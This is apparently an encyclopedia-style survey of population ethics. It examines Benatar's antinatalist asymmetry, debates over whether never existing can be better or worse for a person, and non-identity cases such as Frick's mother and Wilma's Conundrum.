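Benatar illustrates his claim about pleasure with two people. Sick often falls ill but has the capacity to recover quickly. Healthy lacks this capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy, because Healthy isn't deprived by lacking it. Benatar thinks pleasure is similarly good for people who exist, but gives them no advantage over never existing.

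Benatar uses the example against people who assign pleasure a positive number and its absence zero. If we gave Sick −10 for his illnesses and +15 for his capacity to recover, and gave Healthy 0 for having neither, Sick would score 5 points higher than someone who is never ill, which is absurd. Benatar thinks it is equally mistaken to assign absent pleasure a zero and conclude that a happy life is better than none.

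But this sum counts the capacity's value twice. The capacity is valuable only because it shortens Sick's illnesses. If they would have been 25 units bad for him without it and were 10 units bad with it, the lower figure already includes its 15 units of value. Sick's correct total is −10, which is worse than Healthy's 0, even with absent goods still counted as zero. This problem does not arise for pleasure if pleasure is good in itself, because adding it to a person's total does not count anything twice.

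Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, also argues that the analogy is poor. He notes that Benatar's argument seems to make coming into existence a net harm even if the only bad thing in a person's life is a single pinprick. According to Benatar, Brill objects that quick recovery is only instrumentally good, so someone who never falls ill doesn't need it. The presence of an intrinsic good is always good, so its absence is worse than its presence, even though the absence is neutral in itself.

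Benatar replied that he had already established his claim about pleasure on other grounds, so he didn't need the analogy to prove it. He said he had chosen an instrumental good because he wanted an example of an absent good that deprives nobody, and existing people can lack some instrumental goods without being deprived. But the analogy then can't persuade anyone who doubts that pleasure resembles quick recovery in the relevant way. Pleasure would resemble it if its only value lay in relieving or preventing something bad, but this minimalist view conflicts with Benatar's claim that pleasure is intrinsically good.

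Benatar also argues that "pleasure is intrinsically good" is ambiguous. It can mean that it is good that sentient beings have pleasure, or that it is good that there be sentient beings who have pleasure. He accepts the first claim, which he takes to mean that pleasure is good for those beings. He rejects the second because it would give people a reason to make happy people. He imagines creatures called "shmersons", who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. It seems bizarre to him that the world should be worse for lacking them and their pleasure.

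The example is persuasive partly because the pleasure is silly. People may react differently if the missing creatures would have had deep friendships and made great music, as Chappell's awesome lives are meant to show. Most people would think it better that creatures who would be in agony don't exist. But if "pain is intrinsically bad" means only that pain is bad for the beings who have it, it doesn't follow that their absence is better. Benatar's preferred reading allows him to treat absent pain and absent pleasure differently, but it doesn't support doing so.

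In his exchange with Brill, Benatar thinks the two of them agree about what is good, bad or neutral in itself and disagree only about one comparison.

| State | In itself, according to both | Compared with its opposite, according to Benatar | Compared with its opposite, according to Brill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in a life | Bad | Worse | Worse |
| No pain because nobody exists | Neutral | Better | Better |
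| Pleasure in a life | Good | Not better | Better |
| No pleasure because nobody exists | Neutral | Not worse | Worse |

In Brill's column, something neutral in itself is always better than something bad and worse than something good. Benatar follows this pattern for pain but not for pleasure, so he needs an independent reason for the exception. The reason he gives is that his asymmetry best explains common judgments about duties, regret and distant places. He notes that Brill rejects some of these judgments and suggests that perhaps we should regret that happy people were not created.

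### Jemima and the three worlds

Campbell Brown (2011), in *Better Never to Have Been Believed*, argued that Benatar's view has a defect well known from similar theories. Brown's example, which doesn't depend on any definition of "good", compares three possible worlds. In world A, a woman called Jemima never exists. In world B she exists but feels neither pleasure nor pain, and in world C she feels only pleasure.

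Brown took Benatar's view to be that C is better for Jemima than B, and that A is exactly as good as each of them. These claims can't all be true. If B and C are each exactly as good as A, they must be as good as each other, just as two people who are the same height as a third must be the same height.

Brown (2013) reports in *Reply to Benatar* that Benatar rejected this interpretation. Benatar holds that A is better than B, presumably because Jemima exists in B and is deprived of pleasure there. The ranking is then consistent, since A and C are equally good and both are better than B.

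Brown accepted the correction and changed the example. In world B\*, Jemima has some pleasure and no pain, and in C\* she has more pleasure and still no pain. Benatar has written that a life with some good and no bad is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that people should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. On this view, A is as good as both B\* and C\*. But C\* is surely better for Jemima than B\*, so the contradiction returns.

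Benatar could reply that Jemima's life in B\* also contains something bad, because she is deprived of the extra pleasure she has in C\*. But however much pleasure a life contains, we can imagine more. If missing out on that counted as bad, every life would contain something bad, and a blissful, painless life would be worse than never existing merely because it could have been more blissful.

The example is a problem for anyone who thinks creating a happy person leaves things exactly as good as before. If a life worth 20 units makes for a better outcome than a life worth 10, this can't be true of both lives. Minimalists avoid the contradiction by denying that additional pleasure makes C\* better than B\* in itself. Other defenders of the asymmetry can say that creating a happy person makes things "neither better nor worse", but they can't mean "equally good". They could say that the outcomes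 with and without the happy person are incomparable, since two outcomes can both be incomparable with a third even though one of them is better than the other.

### Which disputes are about words?

Some of these disagreements disappear once we replace "bad" with "worse than" and say what the comparison is. For example, Broome thinks Nagel's question of whether it is terrible to die at 82 is almost empty, because dying at 82 is worse than living longer and better than dying sooner, and there is almost nothing else to find out. Nagel also thought it significant that life is good because of the experiences and activities in it, while death is bad only because of their loss. Broome finds no puzzle here, because life is better than death for exactly the same reasons that death is worse than life.

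The same goes for other missed goods in the life of someone who exists. Broome imagines that you win a lottery, but a computer fault means you never receive the prize or find out that you won. If the prize would have given you pleasure, the fault is bad for you in the sense that your life is less good than it would have been, even though you never have a bad experience as a result. Someone who says the fault isn't bad for you because you feel no worse may just be using "bad" to mean "below zero". Minimalists really do disagree with Broome, because they deny that the pleasure would have made your life better in itself, unless you were missing or wanting something.

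People who disagree about whether an empty planet is "bad" may also be disagreeing about what the word means. If a flourishing population would be better, the empty planet is bad on the negation definition, but neutral, though still worse than a populated one, on the neutral-point definition. Choosing a definition doesn't settle whether it would be better for people to live there.

We may not even need a zero for individuals. Rabenberg (2024) argues in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone* that one outcome can be better or worse for someone than another, but never simply good, bad or neutral for them. He starts from the idea that two outcomes can be on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A trip to the cinema and a trip to the zoo might be on a par, because slightly tastier popcorn would improve the cinema trip without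 making it better than the zoo trip.

Rabenberg considers three ways of spending 100 hours. In the first, you are unconscious until a final minute of moderate pleasure. In the second, you are unconscious until a final minute of moderate pain. In the third, you have a mixture of intense pleasures and intense pains. He thinks the mixture could be on a par with each of the others, and he argues that whatever is on a par with a good outcome is good. So if the 100 hours with the pleasant minute are good, the mixture is good, and so are the 100 hours with the painful minute. Since that is hard to believe, he concludes that none of the three is good. Philosophers who don't believe in parity will reject the argument. But if it succeeds, defenders of the deprivation view can't rely on the claim that a child's happiness is good for her even though it isn't better for her than anything else.

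The central dispute remains, because no definition settles whether the world is better with the happy child than without her. Bradley concludes that a life is worth starting as long as the good in it outweighs the bad, but Broome's distinctions show that this needs a further argument. A life may be good in the sense that it is better than an empty life, one with no good or bad things in it, but it is a separate question whether it is better for that life to exist than not. Broome asks us to imagine someone who is unconscious throughout her life. Her well-being is zero, but we can still sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived. The same question makes sense for a life with 20 units of happiness, so a defender of the asymmetry can consistently agree that such a life is good and deny that its existence makes the world better.

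Benatar can't use this response as it stands, since he compares pleasure directly with its absence and also needs absent pain to be better than pain. He would have to explain why never existing can be compared with a life that contains pain, while no similar comparison favours a life that contains pleasure. Neither definition of "good" settles whether never existing can be compared with a life at all from the point of view of the person who would have lived it.

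## Can never existing be better or worse for a person?

The couple's unconceived child loses something by never existing only if never existing is worse for her than the happy life she would have had. We can easily compare a longer life with a shorter one for the woman who dies at 30, because she exists in both cases. For the child, we would have to compare a life with nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense, but most of their answers treat a happy child and a miserable child alike. This makes it hard to derive the procreation asymmetry from what is good or bad for the child, because never existing would have to be better for her than a miserable life but not worse than a happy one.

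### Broome's argument against comparing

Broome argues that it can never be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were better, never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break the argument into premises, which come to this:

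1. If existing is better for a person than never existing, then never existing is worse for her than existing.
2. If a situation is worse for a person than another, it would still be worse for her if it came about.
3. Nothing can be better or worse for a person who never exists.

If existing is better for the happy child than never existing, then never existing is worse for her, and would be worse for her even if she never existed. The last premise rules this out. The same argument shows that a life of agony can't be worse for a child than never existing, because if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was better.

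Philosophers who accept the argument can still say, as McMahan does, that a life has noncomparative value for the person living it. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, holds that we can benefit or harm people by creating them, but only in this noncomparative sense. Creating them does not make them better or worse off than if they had never existed.

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel finds it hard to deny that never existing can be better for people with the worst lives. If someone's life contains nothing but suffering, we seem to have most reason to prefer, for her sake, that she had never lived. It is then natural to conclude that never living would have been better for her.

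The view that existing can't be compared with never existing also has strange results if an outcome can be better only by being better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, imagine a choice between a future in which everybody has an excellent life and one in which the same number of different people have hellish lives. People alive now do equally well in both. On this view, neither future is better for anyone, so the excellent future isn't better than the hellish one. Most philosophers avoid this by allowing that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. They then have an impersonal reason to prefer the excellent future, but they again face the question of whether a happy life adds impersonal value.

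### Is never existing worth zero?

The simplest way to allow the comparison is to give never existing a welfare level of zero, as Roberts does. Feit defends a more general view, that people have a welfare level of zero at every time and in every possible world from which they are absent. Like Bradley, he uses this view to explain how death can be bad for people after they die. It also implies that coming into existence was bad for anyone whose life is miserable.

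It is puzzling how someone who doesn't exist can have a welfare level. Feit answers that a statement about a person can be true of a possible world in which that person doesn't exist. Suppose Nora never exists. Then it is not the case that she is pleased, and not the case that she is in pain. Feit thinks these two facts imply a welfare level of zero, as they do for someone who exists and feels nothing.

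Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, reply that the facts may imply this only for someone who exists, which is the point in dispute. Other scales don't work as Feit's does. The late Michael Jackson has neither money nor debts, but it would be odd to call him poorer than most Americans and richer than some. A shoe would also have a welfare level of zero, since it feels neither pleasure nor pain, and a contented man would be better off than a shoe. Feit could limit zero to things that might have had a positive or negative level. But then a dead man and a shoe would differ in welfare although neither has any mental states, which is hard to reconcile with the hedonist's claim that mental states determine welfare.

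The view also fits badly with other theories of welfare. On some objective-list theories, a person without friends or knowledge has welfare below zero. Nora has neither in a world where she never exists, so she would be badly off there, which is absurd. Feit could reply that only someone who exists can lack friends in the relevant way, but he would then need to explain why someone who doesn't exist can lack pleasure and pain in that way.

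Feit denies that never existing harms anyone. He says that Barack Obama's merely possible third child has not suffered a harm, because only actual people can be harmed or benefited. Carlson and Johansson think his view implies that never existing can harm someone. Suppose that some event had prevented a man called Greg from existing and that his life would have been happy. Greg's well-being level would then be zero when it would otherwise have been positive, so the event would harm him on the counterfactual comparative account, which Feit accepts. Giving people who never exist a level of zero therefore tends to make every missed happy life a loss to the person who would have lived it. Roberts accepts that there is such a loss, so she needs a separate rule that it doesn't count.

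### Better for her, but only if she exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow the comparison between existing and never existing without assigning a welfare level to people who never exist. They point out that "better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and that all three must exist for the relation to hold. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even when they don't obtain, but people exist only if they are alive. If the happy child exists, it can be true that her life is better for her than never existing. If she never exists, the relation lacks the person it requires, so it isn't true that never existing is worse for her.

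They therefore reject the second premise of Broome's argument, as Nils Holtug had already done. Holtug does not rely on a zero level either. Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, notes that Holtug emphasises that by "no value" for a person who never exists, he does not mean zero value. Johansson agrees that existing can be better or worse for someone, but rejects Holtug's and Roberts's reasons for thinking so.

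Nobody is better or worse off for never having lived, so this is not the procreation asymmetry. To decide what we should prefer before a child exists, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a guardian angel who acts only for the child's sake. The angel would create her if she would be happy, but not if she would be miserable.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that these judgements change in a peculiar way. Never existing is better for the miserable child while her parents are still deciding, but not once they have irrevocably decided not to have her. They prefer to reject the third premise and to say that never existing can be worse even for someone who never exists. People can easily discuss what would have happened if Pope Francis had married, or the further children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. If one of those children would have had a wonderful life,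 never existing is worse for him. This requires only a level of welfare in life that we treat as equivalent to never existing, not a welfare level for never existing itself.

The difficulty is that we can describe a person in detail without there being anyone for whom things are better or worse, as with a character in a novel. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that we can rank outcomes for the sake of a purely fictional person, but someone who doubts that missed lives are losses is unlikely to think this kind of loss matters. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, also call it seemingly paradoxical that things could be better or worse for a person in a world where she doesn't exist.

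| View | If a happy child never exists, is that worse for her? | If a miserable child never exists, is that better for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Never existing has a welfare level of zero (Roberts) | Yes | Yes |
| It has no level, but we can compare it with a life (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve) | Yes | Yes |
| We can compare them only for people who exist (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz) | No | No |
| We can't compare them (Broome, Bykvist, McMahan) | No | No |

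None of these views answers "no" for the happy child and "yes" for the miserable one. Benatar does.

### From four propositions to antinatalism

Draper sets out Benatar's reasoning with the example of Jane Doe, who would have an exceptionally good life that included some suffering. Suppose that the life would contain 60 units of pleasure and 40 of pain. Benatar's inference is then:

1. Jane's pain, if she exists, is worse than the absence of that pain if she never exists.
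2. So her pain is a reason to prefer that she never exists.
3. Jane's pleasure, if she exists, is not better than the absence of that pleasure if she never exists.
4. So her pleasure is not a reason to prefer that she exists.
5. Nothing else is a reason to prefer that she exists.
6. So there is no reason to prefer that she exists.
7. So it is better that she never exists.

Benatar's argument has implications that few people would accept. Parfit imagined a world containing only Adam and Eve, both blissfully happy, and asked whether adding billions of slightly less blissful people would make it worse. He thought the idea that it would was absurd, but Benatar accepts it. Draper points out that, on Benatar's view, adding the new people would make the world worse even if they were happier than Adam and Eve, as long as their lives contained some pain.

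Benatar argues that it is better never to exist, but denies that it is therefore better to stop existing. His reasons are that death can deprive an existing person of good things, and that it annihilates her, which he thinks is bad in itself. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, argues that these reasons fail given Benatar's other views. Death deprives a person overall only if the life ahead of her would contain more good than bad, and Benatar argues separately that almost all lives are much worse than people believe. Leak discusses only the value of death for the person who dies, and draws no conclusion about how anyone should act.

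Leak's conclusion depends on that pessimism, which most people reject. Someone could accept Benatar's seven steps, think that most lives contain far more good than bad, and consistently regard most deaths as serious losses, because the steps don't show how bad it is to exist. Benatar himself has said that the steps alone are not enough to establish antinatalism, and Leak explains that they need support from a claim about how harmful life is.

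### Judging Jane's life by two standards

Draper accepts the first six steps and rejects the last. Draper holds that pleasure, unlike pain, has value only if its subject exists at some time, so Jane's 60 units of pleasure count only if she does. Draper proposes that we judge the two outcomes both with her pleasure counted and without it, and rank them only if the two judgements agree.

| Jane's life | If her pleasure counts | If her pleasure doesn't count | Compared with never existing |
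|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pleasure, 40 pain | 20, so better | −40, so worse | Incomparable |
| 40 pleasure, 60 pain | −20, so worse | −60, so worse | Worse |

The asymmetry requires these verdicts, and they don't lead to antinatalism. Jane's pleasure gives us no reason to prefer that she exists, but it removes the reason her pain would otherwise give us to prefer that she doesn't.

One could instead use only the standards that both outcomes share. Pain counts in both and pleasure in only one, so the happy life would be worth −40 and Benatar's conclusion would return. Draper prefers to use both standards because, on the common-sense view, never having lived would not be better for someone with a very good life. This is a reasonable way to choose between the methods, but it means that Draper's method can't be independent evidence for the common-sense view.

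Nebel shows why it is coherent to hold that never existing could be better than Jane's life in one respect, worse in none, and still not better overall. Rabenberg's outings illustrate the point if we suppose that a trip to the zoo is incomparable with a trip to the cinema, with or without slightly tastier popcorn. Three friends are choosing between three plans.

| | Amy | Bill | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
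| Plan 1 | Cinema | Cinema, tastier popcorn | Zoo |
| Plan 2 | Cinema, tastier popcorn | Zoo | Cinema |
| Plan 3 | Zoo | Cinema | Cinema, tastier popcorn |

Plan 2 is better than Plan 1 for Amy, Plan 3 is better than Plan 2 for Carla, and Plan 1 is better than Plan 3 for Bill. In each comparison, the first plan is worse for nobody. If being better in one respect and worse in none always made something better overall, each plan would be worse than another, and no plan would be acceptable. So the rule fails when some of the things being compared are incomparable.

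This leaves Benatar with a dilemma about the third step. If "not better" means that Jane's pleasure and its absence are equally good, the conclusion follows, but he faces Brown's objection that two unequal painless lives can't both be exactly as good as never existing. If it means that they are incomparable, he avoids the objection, but the conclusion no longer follows. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) similarly argues that Benatar's case rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for good lives to be neutral. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, something worse combined with something incomparable can be incomparable overall. So even if Jane's pleasure doesn't count in favour of her life, it can keep her pain from making her life worse than never existing.

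### Goods with a condition attached

Nebel uses conditional desires to reach the same verdicts as Draper. Someone may want to have a tooth filled next week if she is alive then. Her desire is satisfied if she lives and has the filling, frustrated if she lives and doesn't have it, and cancelled if she dies first. Other things being equal, she should prefer that the desire be satisfied or cancelled rather than frustrated. But the desire itself doesn't require her to prefer that it be satisfied rather than cancelled.

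Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is good only on a condition that requires her to exist. If the happy child never exists, all the goods of her life are cancelled, which is neither better nor worse for her than satisfying them. A miserable life frustrates them, which is worse than cancelling them. The pattern resembles Frick's standards, but Nebel applies it to what is better for the child, not directly to her parents' reasons.

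He finds some support for it in cases of early death. Suppose that an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow, including Ziggy, who is a newly conceived embryo, and Addie, who is 20. Both would otherwise live happily to 80. Many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose 20 more years. But if both would have been miserable, the asteroid seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare him 20 more years of suffering. Nebel suggests this is because many goods depend on having certain desires or capacities. Ziggy has hardly any yet, so his death mostly cancels these goods, whereas Addie's death frustrates them.

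Nebel acknowledges that the judgement about Ziggy is controversial. The account also has to describe misery as the frustration of something good. That suits loneliness or a failed ambition, but agony seems bad in itself, not just because it frustrates the good of being comfortable. Nebel says he is only trying to explain how the view could be true, and he doesn't expect to persuade people who see no appeal in it.

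### Lohmar's case for symmetry

Lohmar (2026), in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, argues that we should give up any view on which pain counts in comparisons with never existing and pleasure doesn't, because he finds no basis for such a view in people's interests. Among people who actually exist, a miserable person's interests favour her never having existed, but a happy person's favour her existing. The same holds for the interests that possible people would have. Conditional value is meant to supply the missing basis, but it has to assume that the value of pleasure depends on its subject's existence and the disvalue of pain doesn't.

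Lohmar also develops Brown's objection that Benatar's rankings are inconsistent. Suppose one life contains 1 unit of pleasure and no pain, and another contains 1,000 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. The second life is far better. If only pain counts when we compare a life with never existing, then never existing is better than the second life but only as good as the first. Yet if never existing is better than the second life, and the second life is better than the first, then never existing should also be better than the first.

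Another problem is that Benatar's ranking of outcomes doesn't match how good he says they are. He agrees that Jane's life may be very good for her and that never existing is neutral, yet he ranks never existing higher. Lohmar argues, much as Bradley does, that anything better than something good must itself be good.

His new argument concerns successive births. Suppose that having a child gives a parent 3 extra units of pleasure, and that every child's life contains 1 unit of pain. On Benatar's view, the parent's extra pleasure counts, because the parent exists either way, but the child's own pleasure doesn't count in favour of creating her. The birth is therefore a net good of 2 units. Once the child has been born, her pleasure counts too, so having a child of her own is also a net good of 2 units. This can continue for a million births, each of which makes things better.

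Judged from the beginning, the whole series has a total value of −999,997. The million units of pain count, but the only pleasure that counts is the original parent's 3 units, because only the original parent exists whatever happens. The series as a whole is therefore disastrous, even though each birth is an improvement when it happens. Lohmar finds this unacceptable, particularly because it would let one person's gain set off a series of births that is very bad by the standards that applied at the start.

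Draper's view avoids the inconsistent ranking of the two lives, since it makes both incomparable with never existing. But it has trouble with the births if we compare two stages at a time. If each child's life contains at least as much pleasure as pain, each birth makes things better by both standards. After four births, however, the total is 3 − 4 = −1 by the standards that apply if only the original parent exists, and positive by the standards that apply if everyone does. So four improvements in a row lead to an outcome that isn't better than the starting point. Draper could judge every birth by the standards of every stage, but then only the first would clearly be an improvement.

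Lohmar concludes that we have to choose between symmetrical views. Either existing can be better than never existing for happy people and worse for miserable ones, or it is neither better nor worse for anyone, perhaps because the comparison makes no sense. He doesn't think this refutes the procreation asymmetry. Its defenders can base it on moral principles, such as a stronger duty not to harm than to benefit, or the idea that a duty exists only if breaking it would have a victim. But they then have to accept that what people ought to do may not match what is better or worse for the people they create.

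### A coin toss between populations

Someone might give up comparisons for the child and say instead that a world with one more happy person is incomparable with the world without her. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, offer a general argument against incomparability of this kind. It relies on two principles about lotteries:

- *Negative Dominance*: one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than, or as good as, some possible outcome of the other.
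- *Personal Good*: if everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people clearly better prospects and nobody worse ones, that lottery is better.

To apply the argument to new people, suppose that a fair coin decides whether two possible children, Leo and Mia, will exist.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Only Leo exists, with a life worth 20 | Only Mia exists, with a life worth 20 |
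| Lottery 2 | Both exist, with lives worth 21 | Neither exists |

Each child has a 50% chance of existing in either lottery. Lottery 2 gives each of them a better life if they exist, so by Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better. But if adding a happy person always makes a world incomparable with the original, then a world with one child is incomparable with a world with two and with a world with none. The extra unit of wellbeing in Lottery 2 doesn't change this, because small improvements don't normally make incomparable things comparable. No outcome of Lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 isn't better.

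Personal Good is hard for defenders of the asymmetry to reject, because it compares people's prospects without assuming anything about the value of never existing. Some egalitarians have rejected principles of this kind, but concern for equality wouldn't help defenders much, since Lottery 2 treats the children alike. Defenders can't say that worlds with and without a happy person are equally good, because Brown's objection rules that out too.

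Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparability would do best to reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it is especially natural for those who take "incomparable" to mean that it is indeterminate which of several rankings is correct. Suppose that a life worth 20 adds *v* to the value of the world, that a life worth 21 adds *v* + 1, and that it is indeterminate whether *v* is positive or negative. Lottery 1 is then worth *v* however the coin lands. Lottery 2 is worth 2*v* + 2 for heads and 0 for tails, which averages *v* + 1. So Lottery 2 is better whatever *v* is, although it is indeterminate whether a world with one child is better than a world with none.

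This saves incomparability, but it means defenders of the asymmetry can't say that the couple's not having a happy child is definitely no loss to the world. They can say only that it is indeterminate whether it is a loss.

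## What follows for choices if missed happiness counts for nothing

Someone deciding whether to have a child gets little guidance from the claim that it is indeterminate whether a happy child would make the world better. Defenders of the asymmetry can instead offer a theory about which choices are permissible, without judging the value of whole worlds. When the only options are to create a person or not, they can forbid creating miserable people and permit everything else. Saying what is permissible is much harder when each option creates a different person, or when there are three options instead of two.

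### The mother's two possible children

Frick describes a woman who has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one, and she could have the very happy one without any sacrifice. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong moral reason to have the very happy child. But if she has the moderately happy child, nobody is worse off, because he has a good life and would not otherwise have existed, and the very happy child never exists. The non-identity problem is how to explain what is wrong with her choice. Parfit's case of the 14-year-old girl raises the same problem.

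Frick compares her with a pregnant woman who could have a simple procedure to make her child happier. If the pregnant woman refuses, her child is worse off than he would have been. Parfit thought that this makes no moral difference. Someone could instead hold that only the pregnant woman wrongs anybody, but that still leaves the other woman's reason unexplained.

The problem also arises for whole populations. In one of Pummer's examples, a policy of cutting carbon emissions would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now, but would greatly improve the quality of life two centuries later. As in Parfit's example of using up the world's resources, the choice would also affect who is born. If we carry on as usual, the people alive then will have no complaint, as long as their lives are worth living. Yet it seems clear that we ought to adopt the policy.

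Several theories limit whose well-being matters in order to secure the asymmetry. Presentism, which Frick finds in Heyd's work, counts only people who already exist. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Both leave out a miserable child whose existence depends on the choice. Ben Bradley has described, without endorsing it, an asymmetrical necessitarianism that counts everyone's misery but only the happiness of people who will exist anyway. This yields both halves of the asymmetry by stipulating them, but it doesn't help with the mother's choice, since which child exists depends on what she does. Actualism, of which Parfit's Narrow Principle is one form, counts the people who actually live at some time. If she has the moderately happy child, he is the only one of the two who counts, and no alternative was better for him.

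| Theory | Is there a reason not to create a miserable child? | Is there a reason to create a happy child? | Is there a reason to have the very happy child instead of the moderately happy one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | No | No | No |
| Necessitarianism | No | No | No |
| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | Yes | No | No |
| Actualism | Only if you create the child | Only if you create the child | No |
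| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The common-sense answers are yes, no and yes, and none of these theories gives all three. Frick proposed the conditional-reasons view to try to get all three, and Pummer and Aaron have since tried other ways.

Pummer distinguishes reasons that can make an act a duty from reasons that can only make it permissible. The suffering in a possible life is a reason of the first kind against creating it, even if the life would be happy overall. The happiness in it is a reason of the second kind, so it can justify creating the person but never require it. If the people who live under the carbon policy would suffer less than the different people who would otherwise live, we can have a duty to adopt it. But if Frick's two children would suffer equally and differ only in happiness, these reasons don't seem to favour the very happy child.

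Aaron's theory covers that case. Suppose one possible child would live 30 good years and another 70, and neither would suffer at all. Aaron thinks we have reason to prevent the misfortune of falling short of one's potential, measured by what human beings can achieve rather than what the particular child could have. So the child who dies at 30 suffers a greater misfortune than the one who dies at 70, even though he could never have been better off. Aaron uses the human standard because a boy born with a disease that limits him to the well-being of a contented dog seems very unfortunate, while the dog does not. Levels of well-being that people are very unlikely to reach count for little, so missing out on a million happy years is only a slight misfortune.

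However, nearly everyone falls short of human potential, so this theory seems to give some reason against creating nearly anyone. The good in a happy life would have to cancel that reason without counting in favour of creating that life, which is the combination McMahan found so hard to explain.

### Theories that wait for the choice

The "only if" answers in the table point to a separate problem with actualism. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) discuss theories on which an act's wrongness can depend on whether the agent does it. On the simplest of these theories, you may do something if and only if nothing else you could do would be better for the people who actually exist.

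Suppose you could create Adam with a life worth −5. If you do, he is actual and you have acted wrongly, but if you don't, the theory implies that creating him would have been fine, because he isn't actual. Yet the wrongness of creating a miserable person surely doesn't depend on whether anybody does it. Now suppose you must create either Adam at −5 or Eve at −100. As with Jack and Jill, whichever choice you make is wrong, and the other would have been permissible. The philosopher Daniel Cohen suggests adding a rule that people who are deciding should minimise the wrongness they expect, which here means creating Adam. But they would still know that they were doing wrong and that creating Eve would have been permissible.

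Caspar Hare proposed a theory that Campbell and Kaczmarek call conditional maximization. An act is permissible if and only if it is best for the people who would exist if you did it. On this theory, creating Adam is wrong whether or not you do it, but if the only alternative is creating Eve, both options are wrong.

Under Jack Spencer's stable actualism, if any options are best both for the people who actually exist and for those who would exist if you chose them, only those options are permissible. Neither creating Adam nor creating Eve passes this test, so the theory needs a supplement, and Spencer offers two. On the hardline version, every option that fails is impermissible. On the hierarchical version, if no option passes, you may choose the one with the least regret, which is the gap between how well the people who would exist under an option do and how well they could have done. The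 regret is 5 for creating Adam and 100 for creating Eve, so on this version you should create Adam, which is the sensible answer.

### Wilma's Conundrum

Campbell and Kaczmarek then give a counterexample to all of these theories. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, although having a child would meet her emotional needs. A cure would let her have a happy child, Pebbles, but it would be very expensive and would seriously harm her health.

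| Option | Wilma's well-being | Pebbles's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | Never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off with 12. Staying childless is therefore not best for the people who exist, so it is wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, their total is 11 when it could have been 12, so that is wrong too. Taking the cure is best for Wilma and Pebbles together, so these theories permit only that option. The hierarchical version gives the same result, since the regrets are 2 for staying childless, 1 for having a miserable Pebbles and 0 for taking the cure. The hardline version also implies that if Wilma does stay childless, none of her options was permissible.

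Wilma therefore has a duty to have a happy child, though it leaves her 8 units worse off than having none. She has this duty only because she could also have a miserable child. Without that option, she would choose between having no child and 10 units for herself, or having Pebbles and 2 units, and the theories would let her stay childless. It is strange that an option it would be wrong to take should create a duty to have a happy child.

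Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. It arises whenever having the child would benefit the parents, and treating the child better would help her more than it would hurt them. They imagine a couple in a poor country who would enjoy raising a child, but the child would do much better with relatives abroad. If the child's gain exceeds the couple's loss, the couple must have the child and send her away rather than remain childless.

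The fact that people may give their own interests extra weight does not seem to fully explain why Wilma may stay childless. Suppose someone else, whose own well-being is not at stake, makes the decision. Not creating Pebbles still seems permissible when creating her happy would leave Wilma worse off, but the theories forbid that choice.

They also consider two repairs. One permits every option when none passes Spencer's test. On the other, Wilma can foresee that she won't be morally permitted to stop at the outcome she likes best, so she shouldn't have to set out towards it. Both let her stay childless. But suppose her only options are to have no child and a well-being of 10, or a child with a life worth −1,000 and a well-being of 11. Neither option passes the test, because staying childless isn't best for Wilma and having the child isn't best for the child. Both repairs therefore permit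 her to create a life of extreme misery to gain one unit of well-being herself.

### Harms, complaints and a third option

Theories based on harm handle Wilma's case better. On the simplest one, people should choose whatever causes the least total harm. Someone is harmed if she could have been better off, or if she is miserable and need not have existed. Staying childless harms Wilma by 2 units, having a miserable Pebbles harms Pebbles by 11, and providing the cure harms Wilma by 10. So Wilma should stay childless.

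But the simple theory goes wrong in a case devised by Jacob Ross. You can create Anne alone with a life worth 1, or Anne and Bob with 10 each, or Anne with −2,000 and Bob with 1,000. Giving both people 10 causes 990 units of harm, since Bob could have had 1,000. Creating Anne alone causes only 9. On this theory, you must therefore create Anne alone, with a life barely worth living, to avoid giving Bob a good life that could have been better.

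Joe Horton's theory avoids this result. On this theory, someone can reasonably object to an act only if an alternative would have been better for them, would have produced more total well-being, and would not have given anyone else a reasonable objection. Bob can't reasonably object to a life worth 10, because the only better option for him would have lowered Anne's well-being by 2,010 units and raised his by 990.

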